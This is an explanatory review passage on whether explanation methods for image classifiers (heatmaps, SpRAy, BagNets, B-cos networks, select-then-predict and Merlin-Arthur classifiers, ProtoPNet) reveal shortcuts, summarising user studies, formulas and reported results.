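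The other method used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected the network's loss on a test image. When the test image had the planted signal, the faulty network's most influential training images included more images with that signal. To find the fault, a user would therefore have to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. A standard check on these rankings is the share of top training images in the test image's class. This share rose in faulty networks, so a user who relied on it might trust a faulty network more than a sound one.

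### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw one type of explanation. The median ratings were:

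| Participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and TCAV scores had a median rating that amounted to rejecting the faulty network. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning.

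Explanations may have made people slightly more doubtful of the faulty network, even without a warning. Among people who received no warning, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop people from using the classifier. One-point differences may also be due to chance. People who received a warning but no explanation rated the faulty network higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain any other way.

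The paper doesn't state whether the photographs that participants saw contained the planted tag. A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. If the photographs had no tags, the study shows only that people can't detect a fault from images that don't display it, which is a weaker finding than its title suggests.

### Why the experiments disagree

In the wolf experiment, snow covered a large part of several photographs and two errors made its role plain, so the heatmaps only confirmed what a careful observer could already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues recommend recreating these conditions when using heatmaps to check for a shortcut, by choosing images that contain the suspected signal and computing the heatmap for the class that signal predicts.

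But heatmaps can also reveal faults that people do not already suspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to find the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The tag was visible and appeared on about a fifth of those photographs, so someone who looks at ten of them at random has an 89% chance of getting at least one with a tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a shortcut appears in only 1% of images, the chance falls to about 10%, and it takes 299 images to raise it to 95%. The person would still have to notice the tag and realise that it shouldn't matter.

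### Studies of easier tasks

In most other user studies, people do something easier than finding an unknown fault, such as predicting how often a classifier will be right. Even on these tasks, the results are mixed.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) had 166 people estimate an image classifier's accuracy using heatmaps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. Each person saw only one type. Those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps did best, although Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures of heatmap quality. The three groups didn't differ in trust or in satisfaction with the explanations. Because everyone saw heatmaps, the experiment can't show how much the heatmaps helped.

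Earlier studies that Kares and colleagues review are no more conclusive. Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people predict the answers of one classifier but not of two others. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted better than chance. Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found that a heatmap's score for locating the object was a poor guide to how well it helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

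Some studies measure trust instead. According to a review that Kares and colleagues cite, only about half of the studies that compared explanations with random ones or with none found that explanations increased trust. Increased trust wouldn't help someone checking for faults. In the wolf experiment, the explanations succeeded because people trusted the classifier less.

As Grote pointed out, people can miss faults even in simple models. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, participants could see how much weight a formula for house prices gave to each feature but still found it hard to spot its mistakes.

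### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

One reason people miss faults is that they can look at only a small share of the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore designed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. It has four steps:

1. The program computes a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photographs, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
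2. It shrinks the heatmaps and gives them all the same shape, which makes them easier to compare.
3. It links similar heatmaps to one another and divides them into groups with few or weak links between them. This technique is called spectral clustering.
4. It looks for signs that the groups are really distinct, and shows those groups to a person.

The last step uses a list of numbers, called eigenvalues, that spectral clustering computes from the links. If the heatmaps fall into *k* groups with no links between them, exactly *k* of these numbers are zero. With real data the groups overlap slightly, so some numbers are close to zero rather than exactly zero, and the program looks for a jump in the list. If the list began 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40, the jump after the fourth number would suggest four groups.

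SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for "horse". One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two centred on the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. SpRAy's eigenvalues for "aeroplane" also had large jumps, which exposed the deep network's use of blue padding that the researchers had missed by eye.

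This is the best evidence here that explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspected. SpRAy can find a shortcut without anyone naming it or recording which images contain it, but it needs access to the network's internal values and a collection of images in which the shortcut appears often enough to form a group. A person then has to decide which groups show the classifier relying on something improper. The copyright tag is an easy case, but hurdles are more debatable because they do suggest that a horse is nearby.

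The two copyright groups also reveal a weakness in SpRAy. Both show the same shortcut, but SpRAy separated them because the tag fell in different places once the heatmaps had the same shape. A tag whose position varied between images might not form a group at all. Scanner traces that overlap the lungs could end up in the same group as real signs of disease, because the heatmaps would be bright in the same place.

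Another automatic method, ACE, looks for concepts instead of places. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests each group with TCAV, so the user doesn't have to supply concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step on their planted signals. This step separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

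### Looking for several shortcuts at once

SpRAy groups all the evidence a network uses without separating proper from improper. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues try to separate the two before grouping. To audit a network, they train two more networks of the same design. One is a reference network, which learns the same task from data in which a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, is roughly unrelated to the label. The other learns to predict that attribute.

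For each image, the program divides the three networks' heatmaps into the same grid of cells and ranks the cells by their average importance. It then uses the reference network's ranking to predict the audited network's ranking, and also to predict the attribute network's ranking. What remains after each prediction is a list of errors, one for each cell. The shortcut score is the correlation between the two lists:

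ρ = (1/(*R* − 1)) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ,

where *R* is the number of cells, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the errors for cell *i* in the audited and attribute networks, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is high if the audited network departs from the reference network in the same places as the attribute network does.

Each product *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ gives one cell's contribution to the score, so the positive products form a map of possible shortcut evidence. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute networks gives a similar map of evidence for the proper task. The program combines the two maps for each image and finds eight patterns, called shortcut groups, that recur across the dataset. The researchers chose the number eight and don't claim that the network uses eight shortcuts. A cell can also have a positive product because both networks rank it unusually *low*, so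 the maps can include cells that weren't important.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on five datasets in which they had made an attribute predict the label. In their chest X-rays, 90% of the training images with fluid around the lungs came from women, and 90% of those without it came from men. The shortcut maps centred on the shadow of the breast or on lower areas outside the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. One would expect this from a network that partly relied on the patient's sex.

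The groups also helped predict which images the networks would misclassify. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and the type of network. This ranking is useful mainly for unlabelled images, since an auditor with the labels can find the errors directly. Any two networks trained separately on the same task shared, on average, only about 26% to 53% of their riskiest images.

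Covering parts of the images gave mixed evidence about the maps. Covering the cells with the most task evidence lowered accuracy more than covering random cells in all but one combination of dataset and network, so the task maps seem to mark areas the networks needed. The results for the shortcut maps were less consistent. In one test on chest X-rays, covering the cells that the group maps marked as shortcuts narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups by 7.3 percentage points, but covering the cells marked by each image's own map widened it by 3.2 points.

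The method also needs much more information in advance than SpRAy does. Someone has to suspect a particular attribute, label it in the training data and assemble enough images to make it roughly independent of the diagnosis. The method can then show in which images the attribute may matter, and where, but it can't find an attribute that no one suspects.

Achara and colleagues propose that other programs could suggest candidate faults by finding groups of images on which the network does badly. But many of these programs rely on the network's errors, and a shortcut that works on nearly all the available images produces very few of them.

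## Can a classifier be built so that the regions it shows are the regions it used?

A program that draws a heatmap for an already trained network may misdescribe that network, so some researchers change the network itself. One approach restricts the network's arithmetic so that the score is a sum of amounts from identifiable parts of the image, and the heatmap displays those amounts. Another hides most of the image, so that the classifier sees only the parts it reports. Both approaches constrain the classifier's structure and work when it is trained with only image labels.

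### Adding up evidence from small patches

A class activation map gives exact amounts for positions in the network's last layer but leaves it uncertain which pixels mattered. Brendel and Bethge (2019) removed this uncertainty with BagNet, a design described in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. BagNet modifies ResNet-50 so that many of the filters that combined neighbouring positions process one position at a time instead. Each position in the last layer then depends on a single patch of *q* by *q* pixels, where *q* is 9, 17 or 33.

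The network converts each patch *p* into a list of 2,048 numbers, *h*(*p*), and multiplies it by the weights *w* for a class. It then averages the results over all *N* patches:

*S* = (1/*N*) Σₚ *w* · *h*(*p*).

The heatmap shows *w* · *h*(*p*) for each patch, and pixels outside a patch can't affect its value. The largest patches cover about 2% of an image 224 pixels wide.

Because the average ignores where the patches are, a BagNet can't use the arrangement of an object's parts. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was still among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Older systems using unordered local features had reached about 75%. BagNets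 processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The design also makes a BagNet easier to test. Two edits more than *q* pixels apart change the score by the sum of their separate effects. A tester can measure the effect of erasing a hospital tag, then of erasing only a mark on the other side of the X-ray, and add the two to get the effect of erasing both. In ordinary networks, the effects may interact. Brendel and Bethge found few interactions beyond 30 pixels in VGG-16, an older network, but more in deeper and more accurate networks.

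BagNets use shortcuts too. Brendel and Bethge ranked patches from a whole set of test images by how much evidence they gave for each class. Many of the top patches for "tench", a large fish, showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera, so fingers predict the label. The researchers had not suspected this shortcut beforehand. Similar rankings showed that BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by their text and so confused them with T-shirts and websites.

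A patch showing fingers is easy to interpret. But the heatmap gives only one number per patch, so it can't separate a sign of disease from scanner traces in the same patch of lung.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks keep the overall design of an ordinary network and change the arithmetic of its units. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced the method. An ordinary unit's weighted sum of its inputs *x*, with weights *w*, equals ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos θ, where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* as a vector and θ is the angle between *x* and *w*. The cosine is 1 when the inputs have the same pattern as the weights and 0 when the two are at right angles. A B-cos unit sets the length of the weights to 1, written *ŵ*, and raises the cosine to a power *B*:

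B-cos(*x*; *w*) = ‖*x*‖ |cos θ|ᴮ × sign(cos θ) = |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ × (*ŵ* · *x*).

With *B* = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights.

The second form of the equation explains why the heatmap is exact. For a particular image, |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ is just a number. The unit therefore computes an ordinary weighted sum, whose weights are *ŵ* multiplied by that number. A whole layer multiplies its inputs by a table of such weights, called a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives a single matrix *W*(*x*), and the network's output is

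*S*(*x*) = *W*(*x*) *x*.

The matrix changes from image to image, so the linear map is *input-dependent*. For a given class, input *i* contributes *W*(*x*)ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and these contributions add up exactly to the class score.

Exact heatmaps are not new in themselves. In an ordinary network with ReLU units, the image determines which units are switched off, and the rest compute each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives its exact contribution to the weighted sum. But these heatmaps are usually hard to interpret, and they leave out the constant, which can matter a great deal. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some small networks, the constant accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class scores. B-cos convolutional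 networks therefore have no added constants.

The power *B* is meant to make the heatmaps easier to interpret. A unit's output can't exceed ‖*x*‖, and it reaches that limit only when the weights match the input. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. The relevant row of *W*(*x*), displayed as a colour picture, resembled the object.

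They also had to change how the network receives colours. A black pixel normally has the value zero, so it could not contribute to the sum, just as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives it no attribution. The researchers therefore supplied each colour value *r* together with 1 − *r*, which gives black pixels three values of 1.

### The cost in accuracy

B-cos networks were usually slightly less accurate than the ordinary networks they were based on, and sometimes much less. The table gives the share of ImageNet images for which each network's top prediction was correct.

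| Network | Year of B-cos result | Ordinary | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2022 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 2022 | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2023 | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 2023 | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 2023 | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 2023 | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| Largest vision transformer | 2023 | 75.8% | 75.1% |

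The loss in accuracy was largest for the smallest transformer and for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Böhle and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt lost accuracy because its developers had carefully tuned its training procedure for the ordinary version, but they did not test this by tuning one for B-cos. Large transformers lost little accuracy under a short training schedule, but the gap may not stay small when they are trained to their best accuracy. In the 2022 experiments, B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

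These figures don't show how a B-cos version of a current network would compare. Researchers still use the design. *COMIX* (2025), for example, builds on B-cos networks to explain predictions through prototypes.

The heatmaps did very well on a test of location. The researchers arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of a heatmap's positive evidence for each class fell on the right photograph. An even spread of evidence would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50's heatmaps scored 90.2%, while Integrated Gradients scored about 57% on the same network and 27% on the ordinary ResNet-50. However, this test can't detect a shortcut inside a photograph, such as the copyright tag on a picture of a horse.

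### What an exact sum leaves unexplained

An input can change a B-cos score even when its calculated contribution is zero. For example, suppose a single unit has *B* = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4). The input vector has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 3/5, so the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The first input contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But if the second input falls from 4 to 0, the length becomes 3 and the cosine becomes 1, which raises the output to 3.

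The second input had therefore lowered the output by 1.2, although its contribution to the sum was zero. The sum is exact for the weights the unit applied to these inputs, but both inputs helped to set those weights. A dark region in a B-cos heatmap may have influenced the prediction in the same way. An explanation that predicts no change when the second input is removed would fail Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness for any tolerance below 1.2. Knowing how a score adds up isn't enough to determine how it would change, which is a milder form of the problem behind the impossibility theorem for attribution. In a BagNet, this problem can arise only within a patch, because separate patches don't affect one another's evidence.

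Even exact contributions can be hard to interpret. Some of the networks that Böhle and colleagues trained drew positive evidence for *every* class from the edges of the image and used the object as negative evidence against the wrong classes. Their heatmaps correctly highlighted the edges, which made them look useless. Subtracting the average heatmap over all classes largely removed the edges and revealed the object. The original heatmap correctly shows where the "dog" score came from, but someone asking why the network chose "dog" over the other classes needs the subtracted one. The researchers later changed the training targets so that networks would rely more on positive evidence from the object.

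B-cos transformers are also not fully exact, because they add a learned code to each patch to record its position, and part of the score comes from these codes instead of the image. Böhle and colleagues found that this didn't make the heatmaps visibly worse, and they left designing transformers without these codes to future work.

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers also noticed several units that responded mainly to watermarks, because each unit has its own exact heatmap. As with the fingers around the tench, the constraint made the shortcut easier to see but didn't prevent the network from learning it.

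### Letting the classifier see only a selection

A select-then-predict model seems to give a stronger guarantee, because it hides most of the image from the network that labels it. A selector network takes the whole image and passes on a few pixels. A predictor network receives only those pixels and returns the label. If the predictor is accurate, one might conclude that the selected pixels contain good evidence for the label.

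Even if the predictor sees only the pixels the selector passes on, those pixels may not be the ones used to classify the image, because the selector can signal the label by its choice of pixels. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither is evidence for a boat. But suppose the selector passes on only sea when the picture shows a boat and only sky when it shows an island. The predictor can then label every picture correctly from a patch of sea or sky, but the selector has already classified the picture, and its heatmap doesn't show what it used to do so.

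*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports this behaviour in L2X, a published method that trains the selector and predictor together. When the selector could pass on only one pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel's brightness can't reveal that much, but the selector can encode the digit in its choice among the picture's 784 pixels, for example by always choosing the same corner for a seven.

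They also proved that training can favour such a code. If the image fully determines the label, there are no more classes than pixels, and training penalises each additional pixel, then the best possible selector passes on at most one pixel per image. The two networks develop the code without anyone designing it, because it gives high accuracy at the lowest penalty.

The selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, indicates whether images of the heart or an ordinary chest X-ray would be more informative. The selector can use the test result to choose between the images and pass on only the chosen one. The explanation would then be incomplete, because a doctor would see an image that may contain real evidence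 but not the test result that made it relevant.

### Testing for a hidden code

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the problem into a condition that one can check. Let *v* be the set of pixels passed on, *a* their values and *y* the label. The explanation encodes the label if, for some selections that actually occur,

*P*(*y* | pixels *v* have values *a*, and the selector chose *v*) ≠ *P*(*y* | pixels *v* have values *a*).

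Knowing that the selector chose these pixels adds information beyond what the pixels themselves show. Suppose half the pictures containing a patch of sea show boats, and the selector picks that patch only when there is a boat. The probability of "boat" is then 0.5 given the patch alone, but 1 given that the selector chose it. A selector that always passes on the same region can't encode anything this way, because its choice never varies. Shortcuts within that region can still reach the predictor, as they did in the COVID-19 networks trained on X-rays cropped to the lungs.

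One of their examples shows why ordinary tests may miss the code. Three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* = 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time when *c* = 0. A selector gives the predictor *a* when *c* = 1 and *b* when *c* = 0, so the predictor can be right 90% of the time without seeing *c*. Someone who knew the value of *a*, but not why the selector had chosen it, would be right only 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5).

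Remove-and-retrain gives this explanation a perfect score even though the explanation omits *c*, which controlled the choice. Once the tester removes the selected input, the other two don't help predict the label, so the explanation appears to include everything important.

Jethani and colleagues proposed a better test, EVAL-X. It trains a separate network on inputs with parts hidden at random, so the hiding pattern contains no information about the label. The network then predicts the label from the explanation. Because it has learned to interpret the visible values but not the selector's code, empty explanations such as the single coded pixel should score badly. The researchers also proposed REAL-X, which trains a selector to work with a predictor of this kind.

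Puli and colleagues proved that the best possible explanation under EVAL-X never encodes the label if it can show as many inputs as it needs. In the example with three inputs, showing all of them gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.33, and the encoding explanation gives 0.44. But people usually want short explanations. If only one input is allowed, always showing *a* gives a loss of 0.61 and always showing *c* gives 0.69, so the encoding explanation has the lowest loss.

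Similar evidence comes from text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that were deliberately encoded yet passed EVAL-X's cut-off for detecting a code. With ten words or word fragments per review, the evaluating network was right 83.7% of the time.

Puli and colleagues therefore developed another score, STRIPE-X, and proved that it ranks every explanation without a code above every explanation with one. It uses how much the selector's choice of pixels reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal, which is zero exactly when there is no code. This requires estimating the probability of each label given any selected set of pixels. That is difficult for photographs, because hardly any two share the same patch, and a poor estimate could lead to a code being missed or falsely detected.

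### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues avoid modelling the data by adding a second selector that tries to mislead the classifier. They named the design after a protocol in computer science in which Merlin supplies evidence and Arthur checks it. The Merlin-Arthur classifier has three parts:

- Merlin, the helpful selector, passes on pixels meant to lead Arthur to the correct class.
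- Morgana, the adversarial selector, passes on pixels from the same image meant to lead Arthur to the wrong class.
- Arthur, the classifier, receives pixels without knowing which selector chose them. Arthur answers with a class or with "Don't know!".

Both selectors can use only what is in the image, so Morgana can't draw an island into a photograph of a boat. Training on the boats and islands might go as follows:

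1. Merlin passes on sea for boats and sky for islands, and Arthur learns to answer accordingly.
2. Morgana passes on the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
3. Training penalises this mistake, so Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to plain sea or sky.
4. Merlin's old choices no longer produce correct answers, so Merlin learns to pass on something that appears in only one class, such as part of a boat.

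Arthur's training loss has two terms. The term for Merlin's pixels is the usual cross-entropy, −log *p*. The term for Morgana's pixels is −log(*p* + *d*), where *d* is the probability of "Don't know!", so Arthur's loss is no higher for declining to answer than for answering correctly. The researchers give the second term more than half the weight. In their image experiments, each selector could pass on only a limited number of pixels.

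On test images, completeness is the share for which Arthur answers correctly from Merlin's pixels, and soundness is the share for which Morgana fails to make Arthur choose the wrong class. The developers report each measure for the class where it is lower. With the original code of sea and sky, completeness would be perfect, but soundness would be very poor for photographs containing both.

In the published training procedure, Merlin receives the correct label along with the image. Nobody has that label for a new patient, so Merlin would have to select pixels to support each class in turn. Good soundness would limit how often the classifier accepted a wrong class, if Morgana had been at least as good as Merlin at finding misleading pixels.

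### The min-max theorem and the fish and fruit

Good completeness and soundness together should mean that Merlin's pixels are real evidence. The min-max theorem makes this precise for two classes. For a fixed Merlin, say that Arthur fails on an image if Merlin's pixels don't produce the correct class or Morgana's produce the wrong one. Let

ε = min over Arthur, max over Morgana, of *P*(Arthur fails),

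which is the failure rate when the best possible Arthur faces the strongest possible Morgana. The theorem states that one can set aside at most a share ε of the images so that, among the rest, Merlin's pixels always determine the class.

Suppose we set aside the images on which Arthur fails. If Merlin passes on a patch from one of the remaining boats and Arthur answers "boat", then among the remaining images that patch can appear only in boats. If a remaining island contained it, Morgana could pass it on and Arthur would wrongly answer "boat", so that island would already have been set aside.

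The theorem doesn't guarantee that the patches are informative in the full dataset, and Wäldchen and colleagues give a strange counterexample. There are six kinds of fish, six kinds of fruit and two classes of seven images:

- The first class has six images with one fish each, and one image with all six fruits.
- The second class has six images with one fruit each, and one image with all six fish.

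Merlin shows Arthur a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for every image with a single object and fails only for the two crowded images, where Merlin has nothing suitable to show and Morgana can mislead Arthur. Arthur therefore fails on 2 of 14 images. Yet each kind of fish and each kind of fruit appears once in each class, so someone shown only a salmon, for example, could guess the class no better than chance.

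Adding more kinds of fish and fruit makes this worse. With *n* of each, Arthur fails on 1/(*n* + 1) of the images, so 99 kinds of each give a failure rate of 1%, yet each feature is still uninformative by itself. The trick works because the misleading features are spread over many images in one class but concentrated in a single image of the other, so Morgana can exploit them in only that image.

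### How much information the scores guarantee

To cover the full dataset, Wäldchen and colleagues measure this imbalance with a number κ, called asymmetric feature correlation, which is 6 in the example with 14 images. They also use the precision of Merlin's pixels. For each image, they consider all the images that contain the pixels Merlin selects from it and calculate the share that belong to the original image's class. The precision is the average of that share over the dataset.

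Suppose Arthur's error rate with Merlin is at most ε_c in each class, and Morgana succeeds at most ε_s of the time in each class. Then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(α*B*)).

Here *B* is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, and is unrelated to the *B* in B-cos. The number α measures how often Morgana succeeds relative to Merlin on images that contain pixels Merlin has used successfully for the other class. A weak Morgana gives a small α, which weakens the guarantee.

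Suppose the classes are balanced, κ = α = 1, Arthur errs 2% of the time with Merlin, and Morgana succeeds 3% of the time. The bound is then 0.98 − 0.03/1.01, or about 0.95.

A second formula converts precision into information about the class:

information ≥ *H*(class) − *H*_b(precision), where *H*_b(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

With two equally common classes, *H*(class) is 1 bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss. At a precision of 0.95, *H*_b is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, or about 0.29, so Merlin's pixels provide at least 0.71 of that 1 bit on average. Some images may have much weaker evidence, because an average precision of 0.95 guarantees only that the selected pixels have a precision of 0.75 or more for at least 80% of images.

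The guarantee depends heavily on κ. With the same test results and κ = 6, the bound on precision falls to about 0.82 and the guaranteed information to 0.33 bits. With κ = 100, the bound on precision falls below one half and guarantees nothing. Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a complex dataset. The only general upper limit is the number of different features an image contains, which is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is small in practice. They conjecture that even if a harmful set of features exists, Merlin would have great difficulty finding it. The guarantee of 0.71 bits therefore depends on an unproven assumption about the data.

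### Digits, salaries and hospital tags

The researchers tested the bound in small experiments on pictures of two digits at a time, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. These pictures are so simple that several share the same selected pixels, so the researchers could estimate precision by counting. One set of pixels taken from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The calculated bound, which assumes a small κ, always stayed below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but much too low for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes. The results support the assumption for these digits, but photographs contain far more possible features.

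Another experiment used census records instead of images to test whether the design prevents deliberate concealment. The researchers trained a classifier to accept men and reject women, let Merlin pass on one item from each record, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin passed on education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier still discriminated. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A larger penalty stopped this but reduced Arthur's accuracy to 45%, close to chance. This is good evidence that an adversary can stop a hidden code from working, at least when there are only a dozen features to choose from.

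An outside auditor could use the same approach by training her own Morgana and measuring how often it succeeds. She wouldn't have to understand the classifier, but her Morgana would have to be as capable as the developer's Merlin. Otherwise a good soundness score might only reflect a weak attack. For a record with 14 entries, she could try all 3,432 selections of seven, but an image has too many possible selections for that.

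The theorems also assume that there are only two classes and that every image has a single certain label. Many X-rays have no such label, because radiologists can disagree about them. Wäldchen and colleagues hope to remove both restrictions.

Even a guarantee that held for real X-rays would not rule out shortcuts. In the earlier invented dataset, 95% of the patients with a hospital tag were ill and 95% of those without one were healthy. The corner where the tag appears therefore gives 0.71 bits of information about the diagnosis, as much as a precision of 0.95 guarantees. Morgana could rarely exploit the tag, because few healthy patients have one. The researchers ran into the same limit in the census data, where marital status predicts a person's sex so well that they removed it from the main experiment. They conclude that society has to decide whether the features a classifier displays amount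 to discrimination. For an X-ray, a radiologist would have to recognise that the selected pixels show a tag.

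## Does reasoning through named concepts or example parts make a classifier checkable?

Even an exact heatmap, such as a BagNet's, doesn't show what the network detected in the bright region. Two families of classifiers are designed to show this. Prototype networks compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Concept bottleneck models first score named features, such as "curved beak", and compute the label from those scores. In the basic designs, anyone can check the final step by hand. The earlier step is doubtful, because an ordinary neural network computes how similar two parts are or whether a concept is present.

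### Recognising a sparrow by its parts

Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They tested it mainly on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, which turn a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with a list of 128 to 512 numbers at each position. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is a list of the same length, copied from one position in one training photograph, so the network can display it as a picture of, say, a sparrow's head.

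The network compares every prototype with every position in the new photograph. If *d*² is the squared distance between the two lists (the sum of the squared differences between their numbers), then

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when *d* is zero. The similarity is large when the lists are close and approaches zero as they move apart. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the photograph. It multiplies these values by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

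Suppose the photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow, and the network has only two species with two prototypes each. The similarities for the heads are close to the 3.954 and 1.447 that Chen and colleagues report for such a photograph, and the numbers for the wings are invented.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.09 | 2.49 |
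| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 0.16 | 1.98 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the scores are 6.42 and 3.42. The usual formula converts these into a 95% probability that the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow. The head accounts for 2.49 of the 3.00 lead and the wing for 0.51.

Training has three stages:

1. The program adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Besides the usual cross-entropy, the loss rewards each photograph for having a position close to some prototype of its own species, and for staying far from the prototypes of other species.
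2. The program replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a training photograph of the same species.
3. It refits the final weights. These start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the others, and this stage pushes the negative ones towards zero. The network then relies less on reasoning that a bird belongs to one species because it doesn't resemble another.

Adding the prototypes to six standard networks changed their accuracy by −3.5 to +2.9 percentage points. No stage requires anyone to label heads or wings, but Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs using the bounding boxes supplied with CUB, which is a form of explicit guidance about where to look. Three of the networks scored 4 to 6 points lower on uncropped photographs, perhaps partly because the birds were smaller.

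### When a head matches a stomach

The arithmetic in the sparrow example is exact, but it explains the prediction to a person only if lists that are close together come from parts that look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that parts that look different can have lists that are close together, and that parts that look alike can have lists that are far apart.

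In one experiment, researchers changed the pixels of correctly classified bird photographs to make a prototype match a different part of the bird. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. In one case, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The changes moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of 200 photographs for one network and 93.0% for another.

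This is a worst case, since somebody had to search for the damaging changes. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried a known defence, training the network on photographs altered in a similar way. It cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 points.

In their other experiment, which needs no attacker, the researchers compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs, as might happen if a developer collected species from different sources. The networks scored 80 to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same pattern, but 45 to 50% on the originals. When the researchers removed the compression from a photograph, its similarity to its best-matching prototypes fell sharply, although the bird looked much the same.

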